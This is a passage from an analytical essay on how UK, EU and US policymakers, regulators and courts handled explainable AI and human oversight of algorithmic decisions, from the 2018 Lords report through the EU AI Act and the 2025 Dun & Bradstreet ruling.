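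The committee had weak grounds for that expectation. It had learned that various explanation techniques were in development, and Google, IBM and Microsoft had told it they were committed to interpretable machine learning. In that passage it cited no test of whether any of these explanations matched how a model worked or helped anyone. Several witnesses also thought the GDPR would add to the pressure to solve the problem, a view that assumes more effort can solve it.

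The words "full" and "satisfactory" can also conflict. Alan Fern of Oregon State University had said in 2017 that a complete account of a network would be unreadable, and Lipton had warned that an explanation that satisfies people may only reassure them. A short list of if-then rules can be both complete and readable, so the committee's test, read literally, would have pushed developers towards inherently interpretable models for important decisions. Rudin recommended the same approach later that year.

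The committee distinguished explanation from what it called technical transparency, such as access to source code. Professor Alan Winfield had told it that code will not necessarily show why a system made a particular decision. The committee concluded that full technical transparency might be impossible for some systems, but that regulators should be able to insist on more transparent AI where safety is critical, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

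Researchers at the University of Edinburgh called decisions made by deep learning "completely unintelligible" and suggested licensing critical systems only if they pass standardised tests, without requiring an explanation of how they work inside. The committee reported the idea but made explanation its general requirement. Ghassemi and her co-authors made a similar case for medicine three years later.

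Michael Veale also noted in his evidence that the safeguards in UK law would cover only significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and that few decisions are both significant and fully automated. He gave the example of software that helps staff detect child abuse, where the safeguards would not apply because a person makes the final decision. Yet policymakers hope that explanations will help people in this position notice the software's mistakes. Veale wanted the law to cover such decisions, as a French act of 2016 does for public bodies.

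### The government's reply

The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In the reply, which the business department (BEIS) published as *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), ministers wrote that transparency was important but could be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning, and that overemphasising it might deter people from developing AI. The health department objected most. It expected many important medical uses, including diagnosis, to depend on deep learning, and feared that the committee's condition would disrupt existing programmes.

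This was more realistic than the committee's hope for full explanations. The health department then proposed techniques that could "mitigate or bypass the black box problem". It named counterfactuals and explanations of how much weight an algorithm gives each input.

The counterfactual is the sounder of these two suggestions, because anyone with access to a model can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again. If a risk score falls below the treatment threshold when the patient's blood pressure is entered as ten points lower, that is a fact about the model, however it works internally. It doesn't show that lowering the pressure would help the patient, and another counterfactual might be just as true. Input weights are harder to check because they depend on the method and baseline used to calculate them. In a diagnostic scan the inputs are pixels, so the weights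 amount to a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues published their tests of such maps four months later, so the department could not have known the results, but it gave no evidence that the weights would work.

Ministers were unwilling to promise explanations more generally. A separate committee of MPs had asked for a right to explanation, and Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'* reported that the government also declined to commit to a public list of the algorithms it used that had significant impacts. Such a list would not have required any explanation method.

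### What the EU's experts advised when nobody can explain a decision

The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote the most useful fallback. It published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

The final text of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists "explicability" as one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. The principle covers more than explaining a model's outputs. An organisation must be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and make decisions explainable to the people they affect "to the extent possible". It can be open about the purpose and capabilities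 of any black box, because it knows why it bought the system and can measure how well it performs.

The expert group accepted that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output, and it described explanation as an open research problem for neural networks. When no explanation was possible, it advised other measures, including records for tracing what happened, audits, and clear communication about what the system can do. The system as a whole also had to respect fundamental rights. The degree of explicability needed would depend on the context and on how serious an error would be.

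A hospital that can't explain why a network flagged a scan can still record which version of the network read the scan, let an auditor compare the results with later diagnoses, and tell doctors which kinds of patients the developers never tested the network on. These measures don't require a faithful explanation, but they replace only part of what an explanation is meant to provide, because they don't tell a patient why the network reached its answer.

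The guidelines are not law, and they don't say how severe the consequences must be before an organisation has to give up a black box. The expert group wanted people to be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever AI significantly affects their lives. A company could read that as a firm requirement, or it could cite the passage on black boxes and argue that an audit is enough.

### Guidance for organisations that use black boxes

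The ICO and the Turing Institute gave the most detailed practical advice. In October 2017, an independent review of the UK's AI industry recommended that the two bodies develop a framework for "explaining processes, services and decisions delivered by AI". The government gave them the task in April 2018, and they published the guidance in May 2020.

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute divided explanations into six types. The "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The other five cover who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and how it addressed fairness, safety and performance, and the system's wider effects. Most of that information can come from records and tests. Only the rationale explanation depends mainly on working out what the model did, so an organisation whose explanation tool misrepresented the model could still give people a good deal of accurate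 information.

For the rationale, the guidance advised organisations to consider explanation when choosing a model. It said those processing social or demographic data should prefer interpretable models and avoid black boxes because of the risk of discrimination. It noted that interpretable models often "perform very well" and that starting with a black box may be inefficient. It advised using a black box only after considering the risks, and only with supplementary tools, such as LIME or SHAP, that explain the system well enough for the setting.

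They were frank about those tools, which often work as "imperfect approximations" that can mislead anyone who relies on them too much. Their checklist has organisations tell both staff and the people affected about this limitation. None of the vendors' launch announcements came close to that standard. The guidance recommends "fidelity" as the main goal and, for simple stand-in models, suggests measuring it with R²:

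R² = 1 − Σ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]² / Σ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²

where *f* is the black box, *g* is the simple model and f̄ is the black box's average output. A score of 1 means that the two models always agree. In the example of the two generators, the equal-weight linear fit misses by 0.25 at each of the four points, which gives 1 − 0.25/0.75, or about 0.67. An engineer would know from this score that the fit was poor. A high score is less informative, because R² compares only outputs. The race-based imitation in Rudin's rearrest example could score well and still give the wrong reason.

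Part of the advice on communicating reasons is riskier. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute say that staff who use an AI's output should pick out the correlations "that they think reasonably explain the outcome" in a particular case. In one example, a model predicts that a patient is likely to develop lung cancer. The doctor knows that the patient doesn't smoke but has a family history of the disease, and so treats the family history as a strong factor. This is good practice if the doctor makes the decision, because the patient then hears the doctor's reasons. If the software makes the decision alone, the same procedure selects the most plausible reason from a list and may leave out the one that most influenced the model's output.

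Another example shows how an explanation is supposed to support oversight. A model rejects a job applicant who spent several years caring for family, because it has linked long unemployment with poor performance at work. A reviewer can consider whether that link is relevant to someone with this history, and correct the decision, only if the explanation tool reports unemployment as the reason. If it reports the applicant's qualifications instead, the reviewer may find nothing to question.

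The guidance also recommends training staff about "decision-automation bias", in which they defer to a system and stop noticing its faults, and about the opposite tendency to dismiss its advice. Given what experiments had found, it was sensible not to assume that displaying an explanation would be enough.

### NIST's demand for accurate explanations

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards and measurements, came closest to asking for faithfulness by name. Its August 2020 draft invited comments from people in many fields. Jonathon Phillips, one of the drafters, said that no one wants machines to make high-stakes decisions "without an understanding of why", but that an explanation fit for an engineer might not suit someone else (Nextgov, *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'*, 2020).

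NIST (2021) set out four principles in the final version. A system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes ("explanation");
- make them understandable to individual users ("meaningful");
- make them "correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output" ("explanation accuracy");
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output ("knowledge limits").

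NIST's second and third principles separate two things that the Lords committee had combined in the word "satisfactory". The *Frogger* software at Georgia Tech met the second, because people easily understood its sentences, but its makers had said it did not meet the third. A buyer who checked the system against NIST's list would have found the problem at once.

Some experimental evidence supports the fourth principle as an aid to oversight. In the flat-pricing experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a plain warning that a flat was unusual helped people more than the formula did. A system that detects when a case is outside its limits could give such a warning without explaining its prediction.

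NIST could not supply a settled test for explanation accuracy. "Correctly reflect" sounds like a standard that an explanation either meets or fails, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg had proposed judging faithfulness by degree. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), three commenters connected with the AI company Truera, raised a related objection in *Comment Template for First Public Draft*. They wrote that the draft's treatment of explanation missed some nuance about quality, such as accuracy and whether an explanation of a single decision captures causal influence.

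On its page about explainability research, NIST wrote that AI "must be explainable to society" to enable understanding, trust and adoption. But people have adopted many technologies they couldn't explain, and this wording makes trust a goal whether or not a system deserves it. NIST's four principles of explainable AI are more careful, because the third and fourth, on explanation accuracy and knowledge limits, give users reasons to distrust some systems.

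### A review of EU, US and UK policy

In *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), Nannini, Balayn and Smith examined how much policymakers in the EU, the US and the UK had drawn on research about explanation. They collected documents from 2018 onward from official websites, using the latest version of each. Their main table lists 32 communications, reports and regulations, and a second table covers technical standards. They identified common themes in these texts and compared them with the research literature to find gaps.

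Nannini and colleagues found that policies often rest on "coarse notions" of explanation. Many don't specify who needs an explanation, what it is for, or what would make it good. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper barely mentioned explainability, and a US commission on AI and national security named it in 2021 only as an area for research. The researchers concluded that policymakers treated explanation mainly as a way to manage risk and did less to help people use it. They also wrote that the documents failed to reflect how far explainability was from being a "solved problem".

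They treated the more careful texts fairly, calling the ICO and Turing guidance the first comprehensive technical report by a government body on explaining AI and crediting NIST with in-depth research. But later US policy documents had little of that depth. NIST's Risk Management Framework of January 2023 referred readers to the earlier papers without describing methods or setting requirements for particular users. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, from October 2022, called for valid explanations suited to their purpose, audience and level of risk, as though developers knew how to produce them.

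Their most practical concern was that a rule might let a company decide what counts as an explanation, so the company could choose the cheapest method or the one that makes its system look best. They noted that explanations can also mislead in court, where a person might rely on a false one as evidence. Edwards and Veale had worried instead that people would be unable to use a correct explanation.

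The review has several limits, some of which Nannini and colleagues state. It covers three jurisdictions, and many of the texts were still drafts. The list of documents is not exhaustive and omits the House of Lords report. They don't report how many of the 32 documents rested on coarse notions, so "often" can't be turned into a proportion. Because they judged documents from 2018 onwards against research published as late as 2022, the gaps they found don't show what the drafters could have known.

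### What researchers had already published

A fairer comparison sets each expectation beside work that was public by the end of the same year.

| Expectation | Who expressed it | Contrary work by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks will in time give "full" explanations | Lords committee, April 2018 | Fern (2017): a complete trace would be unreadable. Rudin (2018): an explanation that always matched the model would replace it |
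| Showing input weights can get round the black box in medicine | UK health department, June 2018 | Adebayo and colleagues (2018): some saliency maps barely depend on what the network learned |
| Attention-based systems are among the tools for explaining a model | ICO and Turing Institute, May 2020 | Jain and Wallace (2019): very different attention can give the same output, though others disputed what follows |
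| Making systems explainable gives an organisation better oversight of them | ICO and Turing Institute, May 2020 | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018): seeing how a model worked did not help people catch its errors. Kaur and colleagues (2020): most data scientists missed planted faults |
| Explanations can "correctly reflect" a system's process | NIST, September 2021 | Jacovi and Goldberg (2020): every method is likely to fail some test, so faithfulness is a matter of degree |

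The Lords report and the government's reply, in the first two rows, are the easiest to excuse because Rudin's paper and the saliency tests appeared months later. Fern's remark was in a popular magazine, but the committee had already conceded that nobody could fully explain a deep network. It mistakenly treated this as a temporary limitation.

The ICO and the Turing Institute had less excuse for what they wrote about oversight, because the experiments on pricing flats had been public for two years. In the introductory part, written for compliance staff, they presented better oversight as a benefit that organisations "will" get. They put the warnings about imperfect tools in the part for technical teams. A data protection officer who read only the first part would therefore have had more confidence in explanations than an engineer who read the technical part.

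## How far the claims shaped the rules on human oversight

Vendors and funders promised a lot from explanations, and policymakers came to expect a lot, but this does not prove that the promises caused the expectations. Lawmakers were demanding reasons for decisions long before anyone sold explanation software. Evidence of influence has to be more specific, such as an official document that relies on a funder or vendor for its conclusion, a witness whose advice appears in the outcome, a change that follows the claims and has no older cause, or promotional wording that reappears in an official text.

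Timing is the weakest evidence that the claims shaped the rules, because interest in every aspect of AI grew after 2016. Testimony proves that a company was heard, but not that anyone acted on what it said. Repeated wording shows where a phrase came from, though officials can repeat a phrase without relying on it. A citation is the strongest evidence of influence when little else supports the conclusion.

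If the claims changed a belief, it was probably the technical one that software can supply accurate reasons for any model. Vendors were much better placed to influence that belief than the moral and legal belief that organisations owe people reasons.

### Company evidence in Parliament and Congress

The clearest British case is the 2018 House of Lords committee, which forecast that full explanations of deep networks would arrive in time. It had little to support this besides assurances from Google, IBM and Microsoft, so the companies probably influenced the forecast. However, the demand for explanations was the committee's own.

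In the US, Douglas Merrill, the founder and head of ZestFinance, was one of four witnesses at the first hearing of the House of Representatives' task force on AI, held on 26 June 2019 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). His company, now called Zest AI, sells software for lending decisions. He warned that lenders who use machine learning know what a model decided but not why. He described a used-car lender whose model included the car's mileage and the borrower's home state. Neither raised concerns alone, but together they predicted that a borrower was African American and more likely to be refused.

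Merrill then told the task force that most of the competing methods meant to explain such models "don't actually work." He called many of them inconsistent, inaccurate, slow to compute or unable to detect discrimination, and he singled out SHAP, which his company had criticised in an essay. French Hill, the senior Republican on the task force, had the essay printed in the record. Merrill said ZestFinance's own methods made machine-learning models "truly transparent".

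His criticism of rivals had some basis, since Adebayo and colleagues had published their tests of saliency maps eight months earlier, although those tests covered images, not loans. In his spoken testimony, he cited no independent test to support the claim he made for his own product. The company had been making the comparison for some time. *Four Approaches to Explaining AI and Machine Learning* (Budzik, 2018), an article by its chief technology officer, had discussed LIME and other competing techniques the previous December.

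Anthony Gonzalez, a congressman from Ohio who had worked in technology, quoted "truly transparent" back to Merrill and asked how hard it was to build such a method. Merrill replied that one had to compare all pairs of inputs, and that for a model with 100 inputs this would take more computations than there are atoms in the universe. That is wrong, because 100 inputs make only 4,950 pairs. He may have been thinking of combinations of any size, as in the Shapley formula, but there are only about 10³⁰ of those, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Only the number of orders in which one could switch on 100 inputs, about 10¹⁵⁸, exceeds the number of atoms.

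No one at the hearing questioned the figure. Merrill added that his mathematicians had found a shortcut and could still prove the answer was right, and no one asked who had checked the proof. Lawmakers had heard a vendor's claim in the vendor's own words, and one of them had repeated it.

There is no evidence that the claim then changed a rule. Merrill wanted Congress to encourage regulators to set high standards for checking machine-learning models, and his company had drafted updates to the regulators' 2011 guidance. Such standards would have helped his company, which sells checking tools, but they would also have been sensible. Other witnesses also told the task force about the law. Bonnie Buchanan, a finance professor at the University of Surrey, said that EU citizens have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, without mentioning that lawyers disputed this.

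Zest AI still makes the same distinction in *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), where it separates its methods from "problematic" post-hoc ones and offers its own experiment as proof that its methods are accurate. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* describes a broader comparison of tools from seven financial technology companies with SHAP, LIME and a method that shuffles one input at a time. The researchers assessed the tools' fidelity, consistency and usefulness for meeting US lending rules. The task force could have asked Merrill for a similar test.

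### DARPA's wording at the Pentagon

The clearest case of repeated wording is a short summary of DARPA's programme, the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), which was on the website of the Pentagon office that oversees US weapons testing in May 2022. *XAI* states that explainable AI "is essential" if future soldiers are to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. The phrase comes from DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, where the wording was "will be essential".

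The summary kept the word "appropriately", which some other accounts of the programme had dropped. But it described the programme as if it were just starting, with autonomous systems "on the horizon" and a goal of giving developers a range of options between performance and explainability. It left out the setbacks and mixed results that DARPA's managers had reported the year before.

The web page leaves out the test results, which an office responsible for testing might have been expected to include. DARPA may have supplied the text, since the page names Matt Turek as project lead. The page shows that the aims of 2016 were still circulating inside the department without the results, but it sets no rule and doesn't show that anyone tested weapons differently because of those aims.

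### Credit refusals in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit four decades before DARPA's programme. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and in 1976 added a duty to tell applicants why they were refused. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explains the purposes of that duty in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022): lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reason can correct a mistake or improve their credit.

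Regulators had even dealt with the baseline problem. They described two ways to find the main reasons behind a points-based score in official guidance from 1982. A lender could compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who had only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| | Income | Time in current job |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 15 |
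| Average of people who just passed | 14 | 25 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 26 |

With these invented figures, the applicant falls furthest short on time in the job when compared with people who just passed (10 points against 4). When compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is in income (12 points against 11). The guidance allows a lender to give either reason. The reasons given for refusing a loan therefore already depended on the choice of baseline before SHAP, and a lender could give two different honest reasons for the same refusal long before anyone used a neural network.

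Because the duty was so old, publicity about explainable AI could only change how easy it looked to fulfil with a complex model, and there is some sign that it did. In the blog post *Innovation spotlight*, CFPB staff wrote that industry "continues to develop tools to accurately explain complex AI decisions", and that this held "great promise". Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020), a law firm's summary, dates the post to 7 July 2020.

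The staff stressed that the rules were flexible. A lender has to name the factors that counted against an applicant but need not explain how or why they did. The bureau invited companies to try out new kinds of notice under programmes that offered some legal protection. It also listed the accuracy of explanation methods, particularly for deep learning, among the questions it wanted to explore, although the same post described the tools as accurate.

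The bureau credited the progress to industry, so it had evidently accepted some of industry's claims. But it didn't name any tools or cite any tests. It did mention Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to make credit decisions, because it had given Upstart a letter about how it would apply the rules. The post doesn't mention ZestFinance or the previous year's hearing, and the dates alone aren't enough to link the post to either.

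Two years later, the CFPB took a much harder line in a circular, which Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) dates to 26 May 2022. The bureau told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In the first endnote, it wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

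This is close to Rudin's objection of 2018, although the endnote cites no research. The rest of the circular relies on older rules that in effect require faithful explanations. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender may not leave out a main reason or tick the nearest item on a standard form. A bank that ran SHAP and reported the most sensible-sounding factor, but left a more important one out of the notice, would break these rules.

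The bureau also put a notice above the 2020 post, calling it an "incomplete description" of the law. A director chosen by President Trump led the bureau in 2020, and one chosen by President Biden led it in 2022. The documents don't show whether the research or the change of director did more to shift the bureau's position.

Politics clearly affected the bureau's decision to withdraw the circular on 12 May 2025, under the second Trump administration. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it among the dozens of documents withdrawn at the same time. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". The notice above the 2020 post still refers readers to the withdrawn circular for more information.

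Withdrawing the circular did not repeal the Act or the regulation it was based on. NCLC (2025), a group of consumer lawyers, explains how other lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in court. Lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, but the bureau's warning that explanation software may be impossible to validate is no longer current.

### The drafting of the EU AI Act

The European Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right to know the logic involved in certain automated decisions. The GDPR repeated the phrase "logic involved" when it was adopted in April 2016, less than four months before DARPA published its call. Because the phrase came from the older law, neither DARPA nor a vendor can have been its source.

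The AI Act is more likely to show influence, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, after years of publicity. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit or sort job applications. Nannini and colleagues trace the proposal to the Commission's White Paper of 2020 and the expert group's ethics guidelines of 2019. IBM and Google each had an employee among the group's 52 members, so both had access. But the guidelines expressed more doubt about explaining neural networks than either company's advertising had, which counts against the idea that the companies used their seats to sell explanation software.

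The member states, meeting in the Council, agreed their own version of the Act in December 2022. The table compares the passages on explanation and oversight. A deployer, which the earlier drafts called a user, is an organisation that uses the system.

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: what transparency is for | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Users can understand the system and use it appropriately | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately |
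| Article 14: what overseers must be able to understand | They "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | They "understand" them | They "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Article 14: tools for interpreting the output | Overseers take account of them "in particular" | They are one example of what to consider | They are one example of what to consider |
| A person's right to an explanation | None | None | Article 86 |

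Successive drafts of Article 14 of the EU AI Act required less of overseers. The Council was right to drop the requirement that they "fully" understand a system's limitations, because nobody fully understands those of a large neural network. The final article is still demanding. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override it or stop the system.

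The Act comes closest to the vendors' claims when it refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available". The phrase implies that such tools exist, but not that they are faithful. The final Article 13 is also cautious. The instructions for a system must describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such ability can omit the description and still comply.

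The European Parliament introduced Article 86 of the AI Act in June 2023, when much of the research critical of explanation methods was already public. If a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article also applies when an official or employee makes the final decision, a case that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out. Michael Veale had pointed out that gap to the Lords committee.

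The "right to explanation" also requires less than its title suggests. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 540, and a loan officer refuses everyone under 600 unless they own a house. The bank could explain that it refused the applicant because they scored under 600 and rent their home. That accurately describes the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was 540. A court may require the bank to explain the score as well, but the text does not clearly require it.

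Nothing in these drafts shows that advertising or DARPA's programme shaped the Act. The Commission said it required transparency because some systems are too opaque or complex for people to understand, a concern that also appears in the GDPR dispute and the ethics guidelines. Vendors may still have influenced the Act through private lobbying that left no trace in the published versions.

These duties have not been tested in practice, because most are not yet in force. The final Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in June 2026 the Parliament adopted changes that postponed it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 gives providers of stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and leaves the oversight duties unchanged. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is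 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on a system being classified as high-risk. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" because the delay did not change the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which Raposo considers too demanding.

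### Whether the Act requires explanation methods

Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues, most of them researchers at the European Commission, argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that Articles 13 and 14 do not require explainable AI. They wrote that the Act does not require explanation methods or ban black-box models, and that it pursues its aims through documentation, transparency and human oversight. Co-author Gabriele Mazzini had led the drafting of the proposal, so the paper is good evidence of what the Commission intended, though a court could interpret the final text differently.

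On this reading, interpreting an output is different from explaining a model. A doctor can correctly interpret a risk score of 80% by knowing that about 80 in 100 patients with that score had the disease, and that the developers never tested the system on children. Both facts come from the kind of testing that Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended for medicine, and neither requires a saliency map.

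Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agree that the Act sets no precise threshold, but expect explainability to become a requirement in practice. They reason that companies can't be sure what regulators will accept, and that the ethics guidelines and the GDPR both point towards explanations. They also rely on a proposed directive on liability, under which courts would sometimes have presumed that an AI system caused the harm. A company with a good explanation of its system would have found it easier to rebut that presumption.

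Part of this argument is now out of date. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the liability proposal. Chung and colleagues wrote that the Act makes no reference to explainability, but they were citing the 2021 draft. The version that Parliament approved in March 2024 contained a right to explanation.

Panigutti's reading fits the text of Articles 13 and 14 better, but Chung and colleagues may be right about how companies will behave. A provider that has to show an inspector how overseers can interpret its system may find it cheaper to produce a chart of SHAP scores than to test whether the overseers catch errors. Chung and colleagues fear that the law would then become a "box-ticking" exercise.

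They also suggest that the influence may have run the other way, writing that upcoming laws had led companies to market "half-baked" explanation products. IBM's 2018 launch fits this description, because IBM promoted its record-keeping as help with the GDPR, which had taken effect four months earlier. A rule that requires explanations creates customers for explanation software, whether or not the software works. Where law and marketing use the same language, the marketing may have taken it from the law.

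### What a refused phone customer can find out

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, said more about what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer as too great a risk. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved in the credit check. Once that ruling was final, the customer went to another court to enforce it, but that court did not know what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over.

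On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a credit scoring case that the person scored has a right to an explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result. The central passage, quoted in the commentary *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* on the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, stresses that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used.

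The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the computation. A sentence generator like the one for *Frogger* would not meet this requirement, however natural its reasons sounded. Nor would a general leaflet about credit scoring, which Wachter and her co-authors had thought the binding articles allowed. Handing over the formula or a description of every step would also be insufficient, because the customer could not follow it. The judges wanted explanations to be both faithful and understandable, much as NIST had in its principles.

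They also suggested that a company could do this by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, for instance that they would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. The UK health department had proposed counterfactuals of this kind in 2018, and they are easier to check than importance scores.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see. This matters because customers usually can't test for themselves whether an explanation is faithful. The court did not rule on SHAP, LIME or any other method, so companies still have to work out whether their software meets the standard.

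### Do oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Both the AI Act and the GDPR assume that a person can usefully step in when software makes a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement, which may include understanding how the system works. Green found that these policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee the software effectively, and that the available evidence suggests they mostly can't.

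More seriously, he charges that such rules can make a flawed system acceptable. An agency can adopt a doubtful risk score by pointing out that an official has the final say. If the score then causes harm, the official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the reports carried written warnings and the score did not decide the sentence. The judges' discretion thus became a reason to allow a formula that neither they nor the defendants could examine.

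Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit its case for public approval before adopting the algorithm. Article 14 does not expressly require such evidence. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and her colleagues followed a biased model even when heat maps exposed the bias. Green's conclusion may be too sweeping, since people in the maze experiments rejected wrong advice more often when an explanation made the advice easy to check. Still, the difference between the two studies supports his demand for evidence about each system, because oversight worked in one setting and not in the other.

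The best reply to Green is that the person affected by a decision has more reason to look for a mistake than an official with a queue of cases. An applicant who learns that a bank refused a loan over an unpaid debt may know that the debt belongs to someone else, which no overseer could tell from the screen. Helping applicants catch such mistakes was part of Congress's purpose in 1976 when it required lenders to explain credit refusals, and it doesn't depend on the official being alert. A duty to give accurate reasons can also keep an unsuitable model out of use, as the CFPB's circular would have done.

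Green's criticism and this reply are mostly about different duties. His argument counts more against a rule that an official must watch the software than against a rule that a company must tell people the true reasons, provided someone can check whether those reasons are true. If nobody can, a false explanation may be worse than none, because it leads people to contest the wrong thing. Edwards and Veale's warning about rights that people lack the means to use also applies. The customer in the Austrian case, which began over a phone contract worth €10 a month, had already won a final judgment and still had to return to court to learn how the score was produced.
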